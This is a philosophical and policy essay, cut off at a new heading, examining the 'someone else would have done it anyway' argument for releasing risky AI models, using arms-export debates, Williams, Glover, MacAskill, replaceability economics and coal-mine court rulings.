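# "Someone Else Would Have Done It Anyway" as a Reason to Release AI

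## What the argument claims and what a release decision involves

The inevitability argument is the claim that an act is permissible, or at least less wrong, because its result would have happened anyway. Arms exporters and scientists used it long before developers of artificial intelligence (AI) did. In AI, the act is usually releasing a system with a risky ability, such as finding software flaws that attackers can exploit. The developer argues that a competitor would soon have released something similar.

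Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's chatbots, applied the argument to his own career. In May 2023 he told the New York Times that he found it hard to see how to stop bad actors from misusing AI. Fortune (2023) reported that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, applied this argument to weapons. On 25 July 2002 he said that Britain could shut down its defence industry, but the result would be "that someone else supplies the arms that we supply". *If I don’t do it somebody else will*, an essay on the philosophy website Butterflies and Wheels, quotes the remark from The Mirror. Seventeen days earlier, his government had loosened its rules on exporting military components, in a statement about British parts for F-16 fighter jets that the United States would pass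 on to Israel. IPPR's *The Missing Link in Labour’s Foreign Policy* (2002), a think-tank report from that autumn, puts "If we don't sell, others will" first among the arms-export lobby's four core arguments.

### The premises

The fullest philosophical treatment of the arms version is by Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, who names it the "inconsequence argument". For the release of an AI model it goes like this:

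1. If we release this model, a certain harm will follow.
2. If we do not release it, someone else will release a comparable model, and the same harm will follow.
3. So our release makes no difference to the harm.
4. An act that makes no difference to a harm is not wrong on account of that harm.
5. Therefore our release is not wrong on account of that harm.

Premise 2 is a forecast of what other people will do, while premise 4 is a moral principle that evidence about competitors could not establish. Premise 3 follows from premise 2 only if "comparable" and "the same" are strictly true, meaning that the same ability has to reach the same people at the same time and on the same terms.

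Christensen lists what an arms exporter would have to find out before relying on the forecast: how much of which product the buyer wants and when, what other suppliers offer and when, whether they can meet the demand, whether their governments might refuse a licence, and what they charge. A difference in price alone can undermine the argument. Suppose Britain and the United States both offer weapons to Bahrain and Britain's are cheaper. A British sale then leaves the Bahraini government with money to spend on more weapons, even though the Americans would have sold it the original order.

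It also matters whether the argument is about a past decision, as when Hinton said his work had made no difference, or a future one, as when Blair said a British withdrawal would make none. Christensen shows why the two need separate treatment by describing a weapons seller who has strong evidence that nobody else is offering the same weapons in the same quantity or at the same price. The seller goes ahead, and later learns that others were offering them all along. The sale made no difference, but the seller had every reason to think it would when making it. In a companion case, an official approves a sale without consulting the evidence, and it is only by luck that the sale is harmless.

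The forward-looking version depends instead on what the seller could reasonably infer at the time. A developer deciding on a release needs this version, since it cannot yet know how things will turn out. Christensen thinks the starting presumption should be against the arms seller, because buyers seldom pick a supplier who has nothing special to offer.

### Four claims that pass for one

"Someone else will do it" can mean at least four things, and the evidence for one may be worthless for another.

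The loosest version of the claim is that it will happen eventually. Eisikovits (2024), in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, traces this to technological determinism, the belief that nobody can stop an innovation once people have started working on it. He notes that companies whose business is selling AI gain when the public believes this, and he offers smartphones as a counterexample, since American school districts began to ban them after years in which they seemed a fact of life. *But it will happen anyway*, a post on Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, accepts more of the prediction, agreeing that technologies tend to spread when many people find them attractive and they provoke no lasting repugnance. The post still questions why someone who thinks a practice is wrong should care about such a forecast, and offers two reasonable answers, neither of which is a reason to hurry. The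 forecast may be a reason to work on softening the effects, or a reason for humility, given how often earlier generations condemned things that now seem innocent.

Releasing a model now can cause harm that waiting would prevent, even if rivals are certain to build a similar one eventually. Suppose a developer has a model that finds flaws in hospital software, and rivals are certain to have one in two years. Hospital engineers with private access to the model could repair the flaws in six months. If the developer gives them that access and waits, the flaws will be repaired before rivals have their model. If it publishes the model today, attackers will have six months to use it against hospitals that are still exposed. borretti.me's *On Inevitability* (2026), an essay about superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), puts the fallacy of arguing from "eventually" to "now" more bluntly: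 "I'm going to die someday, so why not today?"

The same essay suggests fixing this by adding a time limit, so that an outcome is "n-inevitable" if it is bound to happen within n years. This gives the claim most AI developers have in mind, that a rival will do it soon. That claim is much stronger than the first and needs different evidence, about what particular competitors can build and are willing to release.

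A speaker may also mean that the thing is already available, which is a claim about the present, not a forecast. After police in Hong Kong used British-made tear gas on pro-democracy protesters in 2014, the British foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, replied that "CS gas is available from large numbers of sources around the world" and that the police could buy it from the United States. Christensen treats this reply as a standard case of the inconsequence argument. Developers can check such a claim about an AI model by giving existing models the same tasks and comparing the results. They need to choose the tasks carefully because, as Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a model can be an adequate substitute for finding flaws in software but not for carrying out a whole intrusion unaided.

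Some people argue that a worse actor will do it if we do not. Boris Johnson, as foreign secretary, defended arms sales to Saudi Arabia this way in October 2016. In a House of Commons speech quoted by The Conversation, he said that if Britain left, other Western countries would fill the space "with nothing like the same compunctions". borretti.me attributes a similar view to executives at AI companies, that the technology is coming soon anyway, so they need to build it first and build it right. Anyone who argues this is claiming that their involvement improves the outcome rather than making no difference, so they have more to prove. They have to show that the rival would behave worse and that their own entry keeps the rival out, since both might end up supplying the market.

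### Excuse, permission and reason

A speaker who has settled on one of these claims may still draw different conclusions from it. They may use it as an excuse, conceding that the act was wrong but asking for less blame. Butterflies and Wheels gives the example of people whom a repressive regime forces to take part in atrocities on pain of death. We judge them less harshly because of the threat, but it doesn't make what they did right. The speaker may instead use the claim as a permission, which is stronger because it denies that the act was wrong. Or they may use it as a positive reason, which is stronger still because it means that it is better for us to act than to hold back.

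Hinton asked for the least of these, and used the word "excuse" himself. Sun (2025) reported that he has since given a different reason for having no "guilty regret", which is that at the time he expected AI to be mainly good and was not very aware of the risks. This second excuse rests on ignorance, and would hold even if nobody else had been working on neural networks. He also does not seem to apply the first excuse to other people's releases. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), he says he thinks it is "crazy" for companies to publish the inner workings of large models.

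The most natural reading of Blair's remark is that it was permissible for Britain to carry on if stopping would achieve nothing. IPPR objected that the British government did not accept this reasoning in other trades, since it held that selling drugs or child pornography was wrong even if others sold them.

Johnson also gave a positive reason to sell, which was that Britain would lose its moderating influence on the conflict if it left the Saudi market. That claim needs its own evidence. Christensen remarks that politicians who can point to benefits like this usually do, and are less likely to argue that the sale changes nothing. The two arguments also fit together poorly, because if a release really makes no difference, it cannot make things better, and the developer loses nothing of moral weight by holding back.

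### What a developer can choose, and what it can take back

A developer releasing a model makes a series of choices, and people outside the company gain more from some of them than from others. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises earlier work by Solaiman that ranks the ways of releasing a model from fully closed to fully open, with control falling as openness rises. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has a similar scale. It gives Anthropic's Claude 4 as an example of access through a programming interface, and Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples of models that anyone can download. The table adds the steps that come before any release, and the publication of methods.

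| Choice | Who gains the ability | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model | The developer, and anyone who steals a copy | Everything, if no copy has left the building |
| Internal use | The developer's staff | Future use, though not what the model has already done |
| Restricted release | Selected users, such as people who defend software | Access, as long as the model stays on the developer's servers |
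| Paid access through an interface | Any customer | Access; customers keep the answers they have received |
| Open weights | Anyone with the computers to run the model | Nothing |
| Publishing methods | Anyone able to train a model of their own | Nothing |

Keeping a model inside the company is less safe than it may appear. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to describe a debate over whether the two companies should stop releasing their most advanced models to the public, and whether they should train new ones at all. Unreleased models had already caused some of the industry's most serious incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. Competitors' behaviour can therefore matter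 well before release. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow the advance of their strongest models. *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* (Umoh, 2026) notes that the limits he proposed depended on coordination across the industry. Some companies' written safety policies also refer to what competitors do.

A restricted release gives a model only to selected users, either before the public gets it or instead of a public release. It is usually meant to give defenders a head start. According to Commey, it does so if and only if defenders finish putting their protection in place before the scheduled public release and before capable attackers get a substitute another way. A hospital that needs 120 days to install its repairs gets no head start from a ninety-day window, or from a year-long one if attackers find a substitute in the second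 month.

With paid access, customers send requests to a model that runs on the developer's own machines. The developer can watch for abuse, bar a user or switch the model off. Some of the model's abilities can still leak out. Rivals can train their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation, and barred users may buy access through intermediaries.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe such releases as "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Users can remove the safeguards with further training and share the altered version. If the developer issues a corrected model, it helps only where users choose to install it. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and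 Z.AI, a Chinese AI developer, produced the framework together, so this account of the risks comes partly from within the industry.

Most open-weight releases leave out the training code and data, so publishing the methods is a separate decision. Publishing them probably helps other developers most, because using the methods takes money, chips and skill, whereas anyone who downloads the weights can use the model immediately. Developers who have read the methods will still know them even if the publication is later withdrawn.

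This matters for premise 2 because "it" in "someone else would have released it" has to refer to the same choice for the developer and the rival. A rival that is about to sell access through an interface is making a different choice from a developer that publishes weights, even if their models are equally capable.

### Terms for the difference a release makes

The hospital model can illustrate five terms that separate the factual questions. Suppose its developer publishes the weights in January and the nearest rival would have published comparable weights in July.

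Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens when an agent acts and what would have happened if it had not. If a developer releases a model and attackers break into fifty hospitals by the end of the year, but would have broken into thirty without the release, the counterfactual impact of the release is twenty break-ins.

Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do the same thing if the agent did not. It is high if five other laboratories are ready to publish similar model weights, and low if the others only sell access to their models.

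The replacement lag is the time between one party's release of a capability and the date when another would have released a comparable one. Here it is six months. Commey studies a closely related quantity, the time until a given group can use an adequate substitute by any route, including theft and distillation. In the baseline of his model, sophisticated attackers wait about 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders about 1.43. At those rates, an attacker has a 61 per cent chance of having found a substitute within a year, and a defender 50 per cent. These settings are illustrative and were not estimated from data, but they show that a single figure for the lag can hide differences in how long each group waits.

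Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what is already available. If a free tool already finds eighty of the hundred flaws that the new model finds, the marginal risk comes from the other twenty. A public release adds more risk from casual attackers, who would never have looked for the free tool and so gain nearly all of the new model's ability.

Race acceleration is how much sooner rivals' later, more capable systems arrive because of a release. If the January release prompts the rival to finish its next, stronger model in September instead of December, the race acceleration is three months. Competitive pressure can also distort estimates of the replacement lag. Suppose the rival would have released its comparable model in July but rushes it out in March because of the January release. The replacement lag is six months, but an observer would see a gap of two months and might conclude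 that the developer was almost perfectly replaceable.

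## The view that only the difference made counts

Consequentialists accept premise 4 of the inevitability argument, that a harm cannot make an act wrong if the act makes no difference to that harm. They believe an act is right or wrong because of how its results compare with those of the alternatives. Utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, measure results by people's well-being. For consequentialists, whether a release is wrong depends on its counterfactual impact. If a rival would have caused the same harm, that harm gives the developer no reason not to release the AI.

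*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a post on a philosophy blog, defends this conclusion. It argues that if everyone else is determined to do something harmful and will complete it whatever one person does, that person would achieve nothing by holding back. Letting them off is therefore "the plainly correct verdict", and the others are at fault.

### A job that somebody else would take

The most famous test case for the view comes from one of its critics, the British philosopher Bernard Williams. In his half of *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973), he describes George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. George is in poor health, his wife has to go out to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological warfare. George says he is against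 such weapons. The older man is not keen on them either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that the post would go to another young chemist who has no scruples and would probably push the research along faster. The older man is making the offer partly because this other chemist alarms him.

A utilitarian says that George should accept, and Williams thinks they would find the answer obvious. Someone will do the research in either case. If George refuses, the weapons will come faster, and his family will go on struggling when his children could have had a better life. Only the rival gains from his refusal, and the rival could presumably find work elsewhere.

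This answer rests on what Williams calls negative responsibility, the idea that if people are responsible for anything, they are just as responsible for what they allow or fail to prevent as for what they do themselves. So if George refuses and the other man speeds the weapons along, George is responsible for the extra progress. Williams traces the idea to impartiality. Most of us agree that it makes no moral difference whether a benefit goes to me or to a stranger, and the consequentialist adds that it makes no difference whether I or a stranger causes a harm. Williams himself thought George would be wrong to accept, because the utilitarian answer undermines his integrity.

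George's case is unusually clear-cut. There is only one post, so taking it keeps the rival out, and George knows who the rival is and how he would behave. But he knows this only from the older chemist, who is trying to recruit him.

### What else changes when someone accepts

A utilitarian who dislikes this answer might look for further consequences that outweigh the reasons for George to take the job. He might be miserable in it, or he might set a bad example. Williams doubts that either would change the answer. If George is miserable because he believes he has done wrong, he is mistaken by utilitarian standards, and in any case one man's feelings carry little weight. An example has influence only if people hear of it and respect the person who set it, and George is too obscure for that.

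Williams could set aside the effect of George's example, but a leading AI developer is well known. Its releases make the news and its rivals study them, so the effect of its example may be one of the largest effects in its calculation.

Jonathan Glover, a British philosopher who sides with the consequentialists, took these further effects more seriously. His 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003), starts with a scientist who goes to work on chemical weapons while admitting that it would be better if his country did no such research. Glover warns that if we accept the scientist's excuse, it is hard to think of any wicked job it would not cover, since somebody can always be found to work as a hired killer or to run a gas chamber at Belsen. Yet he accepts the principle behind the excuse.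 According to *Making No Difference* (2021), lecture notes from a Pomona College ethics course, he concedes that an act that would truly make no difference isn't wrong. But he disputes how often an act makes no difference.

Glover finds that the weapons scientist's choice makes several differences that the excuse leaves out. The scientist could look for a more useful project, which the other applicants for the weapons job probably would not do, so if he takes the job, that project may never be done. Taking the job also makes it somewhat more respectable to colleagues who value his opinion. Refusing it on principle does a little to discredit the field, and leaves him free to campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. He could take the job and work as slowly as he can without being sacked, but he would have to deceive people every day, and Glover doubts that anyone can confine such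 a habit to one part of life.

Glover also describes "spirals", in which the number of people who do something affects how many others will do it. When people start selling a currency, confidence falls and more people sell. Each sale contributes to the eventual collapse, even if it looks harmless by itself. Nobody can say in advance where a spiral will start or how fast it will go. An AI race accelerates in the same way when each release prompts the next.

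None of this guarantees the answer that most people want. Glover admits that someone can always construct a case where the further effects are too weak. His own example is a scientist much like George, whom nobody listens to and who has a large family to support and almost no chance of other work. Glover accepts that the consequences may favour taking the job in that case.

He also rejects two quick replies to the argument. One is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he answers that "the same" has to include the relevant facts, so the question becomes what would happen if every scientist took such a job when an equally qualified person would otherwise take it. That question has the same answer as the original one. Leaving those facts out can lead to terrible decisions. A country in a balance of terror might disarm because it would be good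 if every country did, and then be destroyed because no other country had.

The other way out is to refuse to be the person through whom evil enters the world, whatever happens as a result. Glover names this after the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn and objects that other people may suffer so that we can avoid doing wrong ourselves. He recalls the old woman in *The Brothers Karamazov* whose guardian angel tries to pull her from a lake of fire with an onion she once gave to a beggar. When other sinners catch hold of it too, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks.

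### Harms too small to notice

Some people who say they make no difference really mean that they make a very small one. Glover's best-known example addresses this claim. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes the hundred beans on one villager's plate. Later they start to feel guilty. One of them argues that nobody could notice the loss of a single bean, so on the next raid each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The villagers lose all 10,000 beans, as before, but each bandit now believes he has hurt nobody.

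Glover concludes that when a harm is a matter of degree, we should count an unnoticeable contribution as a fraction of the whole. He calls this the principle of divisibility. Under it, each bandit has taken the equivalent of one lunch. Someone who runs an electric heater during a power shortage might lengthen the blackout by a hundredth of a second, and this counts too. Glover contrasts such cases with elections, which have a sharp line between winning and losing. If a candidate would win by a thousand votes, one more vote adds nothing to the victory.

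Other consequentialists dispute this way of counting harm. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, considers the proposal that each of *n* people should answer for 1/*n* of the harm they cause together. He calls it creative bookkeeping, because a person's share of a joint result doesn't show what that person's own act changed. Kagan still wants to condemn such acts, but he thinks a consequentialist can do so only by showing that the individual act makes a difference.

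This matters for AI because the harm from a release is often spread thinly. A model that slightly raises the chance of a break-in at each of ten thousand hospitals may cause dozens of break-ins, though no hospital could trace its break-in to the release. The bean example is a good reply to a developer who dismisses such a small increase in risk, but a poor reply to one who says that a rival would have released the model. If another bandit is waiting to take any bean that a repentant bandit leaves, the villager goes hungry either way, and a strict consequentialist has to ask what the repentant bandit's restraint achieved.

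### Subtracting the replacement

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), the philosopher William MacAskill turns this kind of reasoning into a method for choosing a career. He asks which careers do the most good, leaving aside what anyone is obliged to do. His first example is a job nobody objects to. Sophie could work for a charity in a poor country and save ten lives a week. Many people want such jobs, so if she turned it down, someone almost as good would take it and save perhaps nine. By taking the job, she therefore saves only one more life a week.

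She also has an offer of a lucrative career, where she would earn $150,000 a year and give away two-thirds of it. Someone else would take that job if she didn't, but the typical person in it gives away very little, so almost all the good done by Sophie's donations would not happen without her. MacAskill estimates that a typical graduate could do forty times as much good by giving as by working for a charity. The donations would pay for two charity workers instead of one, at a charity ten times as cost-effective. Replaceability accounts for only the last factor of two (2 × 10 × 2 = 40), because half of what the graduate would have achieved in the charity job would have happened anyway.

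He then extends the method to jobs that do harm. Suppose Sophie's best-paid option is to be an engineer at a petrochemical company. The company's emissions hurt people, but it would otherwise have hired another engineer, and there is no reason to think Sophie would cause more emissions than that engineer. As she cares about the harm, she might cause fewer. So her decision leaves nobody worse off, and the people who receive her donations are better off. MacAskill says that if the world's worst-off people understood the situation, every one of them would want her to take the job.

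The usual objection to trading harms for benefits is that a surgeon may not kill one patient to give five others the organs they need. MacAskill replies that the surgeon makes that patient far worse off, whereas Sophie makes nobody worse off. He thinks she is more like Jim, a traveller in another of Williams's stories. A captain is about to have twenty captives shot, but offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots the other one himself. Even Williams thought Jim should probably do it.

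Replacing someone can also change who suffers. A trader who speculates on wheat can make food prices less stable for poor people. She will make different trades from whoever would otherwise have had her job, so she will hurt some people who would have been safe. MacAskill still thinks the job can be the better choice, as long as she foresees the harm without intending it. If she does less harm than her replacement, she resembles someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one. If she does as much harm or more, her donations have to do much more good than the harm, because it would not be right to kill a hundred civilians to save a hundred and one. Most AI releases are closer to the trader's case than to the engineer's, because attackers who get a model in January will not hit exactly the same hospitals as attackers who get a different one in July.

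MacAskill's real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran factories that supplied the German army and used the money to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews. He also deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have. MacAskill argues that anyone who thinks it is always wrong to work for an evil organisation has to explain why we admire Schindler.

He grants that Williams may be right about George's integrity, but denies that many graduates are in George's position. Some have no deep commitment that a controversial job would violate. Others have one that rests on a mistake. For example, a climate campaigner who loathes oil companies may not have noticed that an oil salary could pay for more climate work than she could do herself. He cites Friedrich Engels, who hated his job at a capitalist firm but kept it to pay for Marx's research and printing.

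MacAskill will not apply the method to some jobs, including hit man, concentration camp guard and child trafficker. Part of his reason is practical, since a decent person could hardly bear such work and it would discredit the idea of earning to give. But he also says there are much stronger non-consequentialist reasons against these jobs, and someone who thinks that only the difference made counts cannot appeal to such reasons. They would have to ask who would be the guard instead, and whether that person would be crueller.

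### The careful developer at the frontier

In AI, people often call this the "safer hands" argument, which holds that the world is safer with a careful developer among those with the most capable systems than it would be without that developer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei recalls the reasoning that led to the company's founding, which was that it could lower the overall risk from AI below what it would be if Anthropic did not exist. That is a claim about counterfactual impact. Amodei thinks the risk depends heavily on how developers train, test and safeguard their models, and on whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He does not say that the harm will come anyway, and he rejects the picture of AI as a throw of the dice with fixed odds.

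Some of the benefit is supposed to come from Anthropic's own models and the rest from its influence on other companies, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes safety techniques that others can adopt. Its analyses of risk help the public monitor the industry. Responsible practices attract talented people, and competitors then copy those practices to recruit. Amodei says that when candidates choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so.

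He says that the Race to the Top does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. His argument therefore differs from the utilitarian's advice to George, who does good by taking a job that a worse person would otherwise have filled. Anthropic's founding did not remove a competitor from the field, so much of his argument depends on whether its example changed what competitors do.

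Amodei also admits a conflict within the strategy. The leading company can pull the others up more strongly, he writes, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks a company in second or third place still has some influence, but less. So the position that gives Anthropic its influence also speeds up the race, and the calculation should include both effects.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there would be a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe without the careful developer. Its safety techniques and example lower the chance by two percentage points. Its presence at the frontier also makes everyone move faster, which leaves less time for safety work and raises the chance by three points. The risk is then 11 per cent, so the developer has made things worse even if its own models are the safest on the market. If the acceleration adds only one and a half points, the risk is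 9.5 per cent and the developer has made things better. Nobody knows the real figures, and whether the developer reduces the risk depends on the difference between two effects that are both hard to measure.

Amodei compares the world with Anthropic to the world without it, which is the right comparison for deciding whether to found the company but not for deciding whether to release a particular model in March. If the company could wait until June and keep most of its influence, it should compare a March release with a June release, and its good effect over six years is little evidence about which is better. A founder's comparison should also include what the company's researchers would otherwise have done, as Glover's did for the weapons scientist. Some might have gone to universities, and others to rival laboratories, where they could have made the work safer or simply faster.

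### Staying better than the replacement

The safer-hands argument can fail even by the consequentialist standard. It works only while the agent is better than whoever would take its place. George, Schindler and Glover's scientist all reduce the harm by doing the job badly. George lacks his rival's zeal, Schindler's factories were inefficient, and the scientist plans to work as slowly as he dares. An AI developer can't do much of this if it wants to lead the field, because its influence depends on building models that customers and researchers prefer.

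The nearest equivalent is to give up some commercial advantage for the sake of safety. Amodei says that Anthropic has done this many times, losing revenue or substantial parts of its lead. If so, that is evidence that the company behaves differently from a purely commercial rival. But he also says that a smaller lead means less influence, so the developer has to judge each time how much of its lead it can give up.

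Competition pushes that judgement towards weaker safeguards. Suppose a rival releases a model with weaker safeguards and wins customers. The careful developer needs revenue to train its next model, and without that model it will lose its place at the frontier and the influence that brings. It can therefore defend weakening its own safeguards by pointing to the good it will do later. If it keeps weakening them, it will end up behaving much as its replacement would have, so most of the benefit of its involvement will be lost even though it will still have accelerated the race.

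MacAskill discusses a similar danger for individuals. A person who takes a well-paid job to give the money away may adopt the values of their wealthy colleagues and keep the money. He suggests that they announce their intentions widely, so that backing out would be embarrassing, or sign a legal deed that commits them to give. A company can make public promises too, but it can usually rewrite the ones it wrote itself, and it will be most tempted to do so when a competitor pulls ahead.

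It would help to know in advance what would convince a developer that it was no longer the better option. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That is a different condition, because a company could correctly believe that safe AI is possible even after its own presence had begun to raise the risk.

### An interested judge

The person who decides whether the argument applies usually benefits from concluding that it does. George gets a salary. An AI developer gets revenue, investment and the chance to do exciting work. The developer also estimates the difference its release would make from information about its own models that outsiders mostly don't have. Two rival developers can each sincerely believe they are the more careful one, and at least one of them will be wrong.

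Glover considers the general form of this worry, that most people do not reason subtly and tend to favour themselves, so it might be disastrous if everyone judged their acts by the difference they made. He replies that people understand more than this suggests. He had seen a poster against litter that showed many scraps of paper falling, each with a speech bubble saying that it would make no difference by itself, and people with no interest in philosophy got the point. He adds, borrowing from the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, that a moral view could be true even if it would do harm when widely believed, and that its followers might then have to keep quiet about it. Secrecy is no protection in the case of AI, because the developers who would use the argument already know it and have the most to gain from it.

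A consequentialist can fairly reply that bias is a reason to check the estimate rather than abandon the standard. The check must be strict when the margin is narrow. In the more favourable of the two invented examples, the developer lowered the risk by two points and raised it by one and a half. If it had overstated its own benefit by half, the true reduction would be about 1.3 points, and it would be increasing the risk while believing it was reducing it. An outside assessor with access to the developer's test results could catch an error of that size in its claims about its own models. Its claims about what rivals would have done are harder to audit, because the assessor would also need to know the rivals' plans.

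## The view that replacement is usually partial

In MacAskill's petrochemical example, the company hires another engineer if Sophie turns the job down, so her choice leaves its emissions unchanged. Other people who judge acts by the difference they make think replacement is rarely so exact. They think that when one person declines, the result is more often a smaller amount of the same thing, or the same amount later or at a higher price. If they are right, a developer with a close rival still causes some of the harm that follows its release, and has to estimate how much.

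### Kuhn's objections to replaceability

Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. A common argument among them is that it's fine to take a job in an unethical industry because someone else would otherwise take it. Ben Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* gives three reasons to think people overstate this argument.

One reason is that many firms don't have a fixed number of posts to fill. Jane Street, a trading firm popular with people who earn money in order to give it away, hires everyone it can find who is good enough, a practice Kuhn calls threshold hiring. (Kuhn does not think the firm does anything unethical.) If someone who works there had turned down the job, the firm would have had one employee fewer. The laboratory in Williams's story, by contrast, had only one post to fill.

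Kuhn also argues that replacement would be incomplete even at a firm that limits its hiring, because an extra applicant pushes wages down slightly, and firms hire more people at lower wages. His remaining objection is that hiring is too opaque for anyone to work out what would have happened. Workers don't know what others earn, and firms find it hard to tell which workers are good. He still thinks counterfactual reasoning is sound in general, but he objects to using replaceability as an all-purpose answer when so much depends on the details of the case.

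Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives careers advice, replied in the comments that the organisation had never claimed a worker's direct effect was zero. He estimated that one more person looking for a certain kind of job adds between 0.2 and 0.8 jobs of that kind. On those figures, Sophie would add between 0.2 and 0.8 of an engineer to the petrochemical industry, and the good done by her donations would have to outweigh the harm from the extra emissions.

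A reader called Paul questioned the points about thresholds and opacity. A firm has to set its hiring threshold somewhere, and he expects it to rise slowly as able people enter the field and fall as they leave. A newcomer would therefore displace others, but at other firms or in later years, where nobody will notice. He adds that not knowing how a market works is no reason to assume that one more applicant means one more worker. He would start from the ordinary economic estimate, which is that each extra applicant adds somewhere between zero and one workers.

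Paul's replies seem right to me only about the size of the effect, since an estimate between zero and one still means that replacement is partial.

The same reasoning applies to AI developers. A developer that can't see its rivals' plans should not assume either that they would release the same model next month or that they would release nothing. Releasing a model also resembles threshold hiring, because it does not keep a rival's model off the market.

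### How much of a withdrawn supply others replace

Economists can express the size of the replacement with two elasticities. The elasticity of supply, S, is the percentage by which suppliers raise their output when the price rises by 1 per cent. The elasticity of demand, D, is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases. When one supplier withdraws, the price goes up. Other suppliers then produce more and customers buy less, until supply and demand match again. The share of the lost supply that others replace is:

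replacement share = S / (S + D)

The rest, D / (S + D), is a real fall in consumption. Kuhn uses the same two fractions to show how firms and workers divide the gains when someone joins a labour market.

Suppose a country burns 10,000 tonnes of coal a year, and a mine that supplies 100 tonnes of it closes, leaving a gap of 1 per cent. Suppose also that each 1 per cent rise in price leads other mines to produce 1.5 per cent more (S = 1.5) and customers to burn 0.5 per cent less (D = 0.5), which together close a gap of 2 per cent. The price then rises by half a per cent. Other mines produce about 75 tonnes more and customers burn about 25 tonnes less, so the replacement share is 1.5 / 2, or 75 per cent.

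Replacement is complete only if customers buy the same amount at any price (D is zero) or other suppliers can expand without limit at the current price (S is infinite). Coal is some way from meeting either condition. Software nearly meets the second once a rival has published comparable weights, because another copy costs almost nothing. Until then, people without access to a similar model have no replacement. So the effect of an open-weight release that rivals don't replace is mainly that people get access earlier. Price still matters for paid access, because a second supplier usually makes the service cheaper, and some people who would not have paid the old price will pay the new one.

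### Two courts that rejected the claim about coal

Governments and mining companies have made the inevitability argument in court, where lawyers call it market substitution. The US Bureau of Land Management, which leases federal land to mining companies, decided to offer four tracts in Wyoming that held about two billion tons of coal. The leases would extend the lives of two mines that together produced almost a fifth of America's coal. The law required the bureau to compare the environmental effects of leasing the land with those of not leasing it. It concluded that US carbon dioxide emissions would be about the same either way, because other mines would supply the coal.

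The federal appeals court in *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (Tenth Circuit, 2017) called this the "perfect substitution assumption" and found no evidence for it. The bureau had not shown that other mines could easily supply the missing 230 million tons a year, or do so at a similar price. It had not considered how much coal the country had, how fast mines could extract it, or how much more the replacement coal would cost, even though it had written that coal from elsewhere would probably be more expensive.

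The bureau relied on forecasts that demand for coal would grow, but growing demand can still respond to price. One of the government forecasts it cited included a scenario in which coal cost 52 per cent more in 2030 than in the main forecast, and Americans used 16 per cent less of it. Dividing 16 by 52 gives a demand elasticity of roughly 0.3. If demand is that responsive, other mines could replace all the coal only if they could expand at no extra cost, which the bureau did not expect.

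The judges held that the bureau's analysis was "arbitrary and capricious", the American legal standard for striking down an unreasoned official decision. They said the assumption had no data behind it and contradicted basic economics. Wyoming argued on appeal that the replacement coal would come from the same region and be just as cheap, but the bureau had never said so. The court ordered the bureau to redo its analysis but left the leases in force, and companies were already mining three of the tracts. The ruling is good evidence that an agency cannot simply assume complete replacement, but the court did not estimate how much of the coal other mines would have replaced.

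The second case concerned Rocky Hill, a proposed mine near Gloucester in New South Wales that would have produced 21 million tonnes of coal over 16 years, mainly for making steel. In *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning* (2019), heard in the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales, the mining company's expert said that if Australian mines did not meet the demand, investors would develop mines in countries such as India and Indonesia, and emissions would be at least as high. He also made a version of the safer-hands argument, saying that emissions might be higher because Australian mines kept to stricter standards.

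The judge, Brian Preston, rejected both claims. He said it was not certain that India or Indonesia would approve new mines. India already taxed coal and planned to expand renewable energy, and developing countries might follow Australia's lead if it refused a mine. The company had also offered no evidence about the supply, demand and prices that would determine whether foreign coal replaced Rocky Hill's. The experts on coal demand agreed that other Australian mines, operating or already approved, could meet the demand.

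That last point counts against the claim that production would move to dirtier mines abroad, but supports the broader claim that somebody else would supply the coal. Preston used it again to show that steelmakers could manage without Rocky Hill. If they could do so while burning just as much coal, much of the mine's pollution would have happened anyway. So the case is weaker evidence for partial replacement than the American one.

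Preston also saw a logical flaw in the company's argument. If a mine's effect on the environment is unacceptable, he reasoned, it does not become acceptable because a hypothetical other mine might have the same effect. This objection would hold even if replacement were complete. He refused permission for the mine and said that its effects on planning, the landscape and the community were reason enough even without its emissions, which were a further reason.

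### Later rulings, including one that accepted substitution

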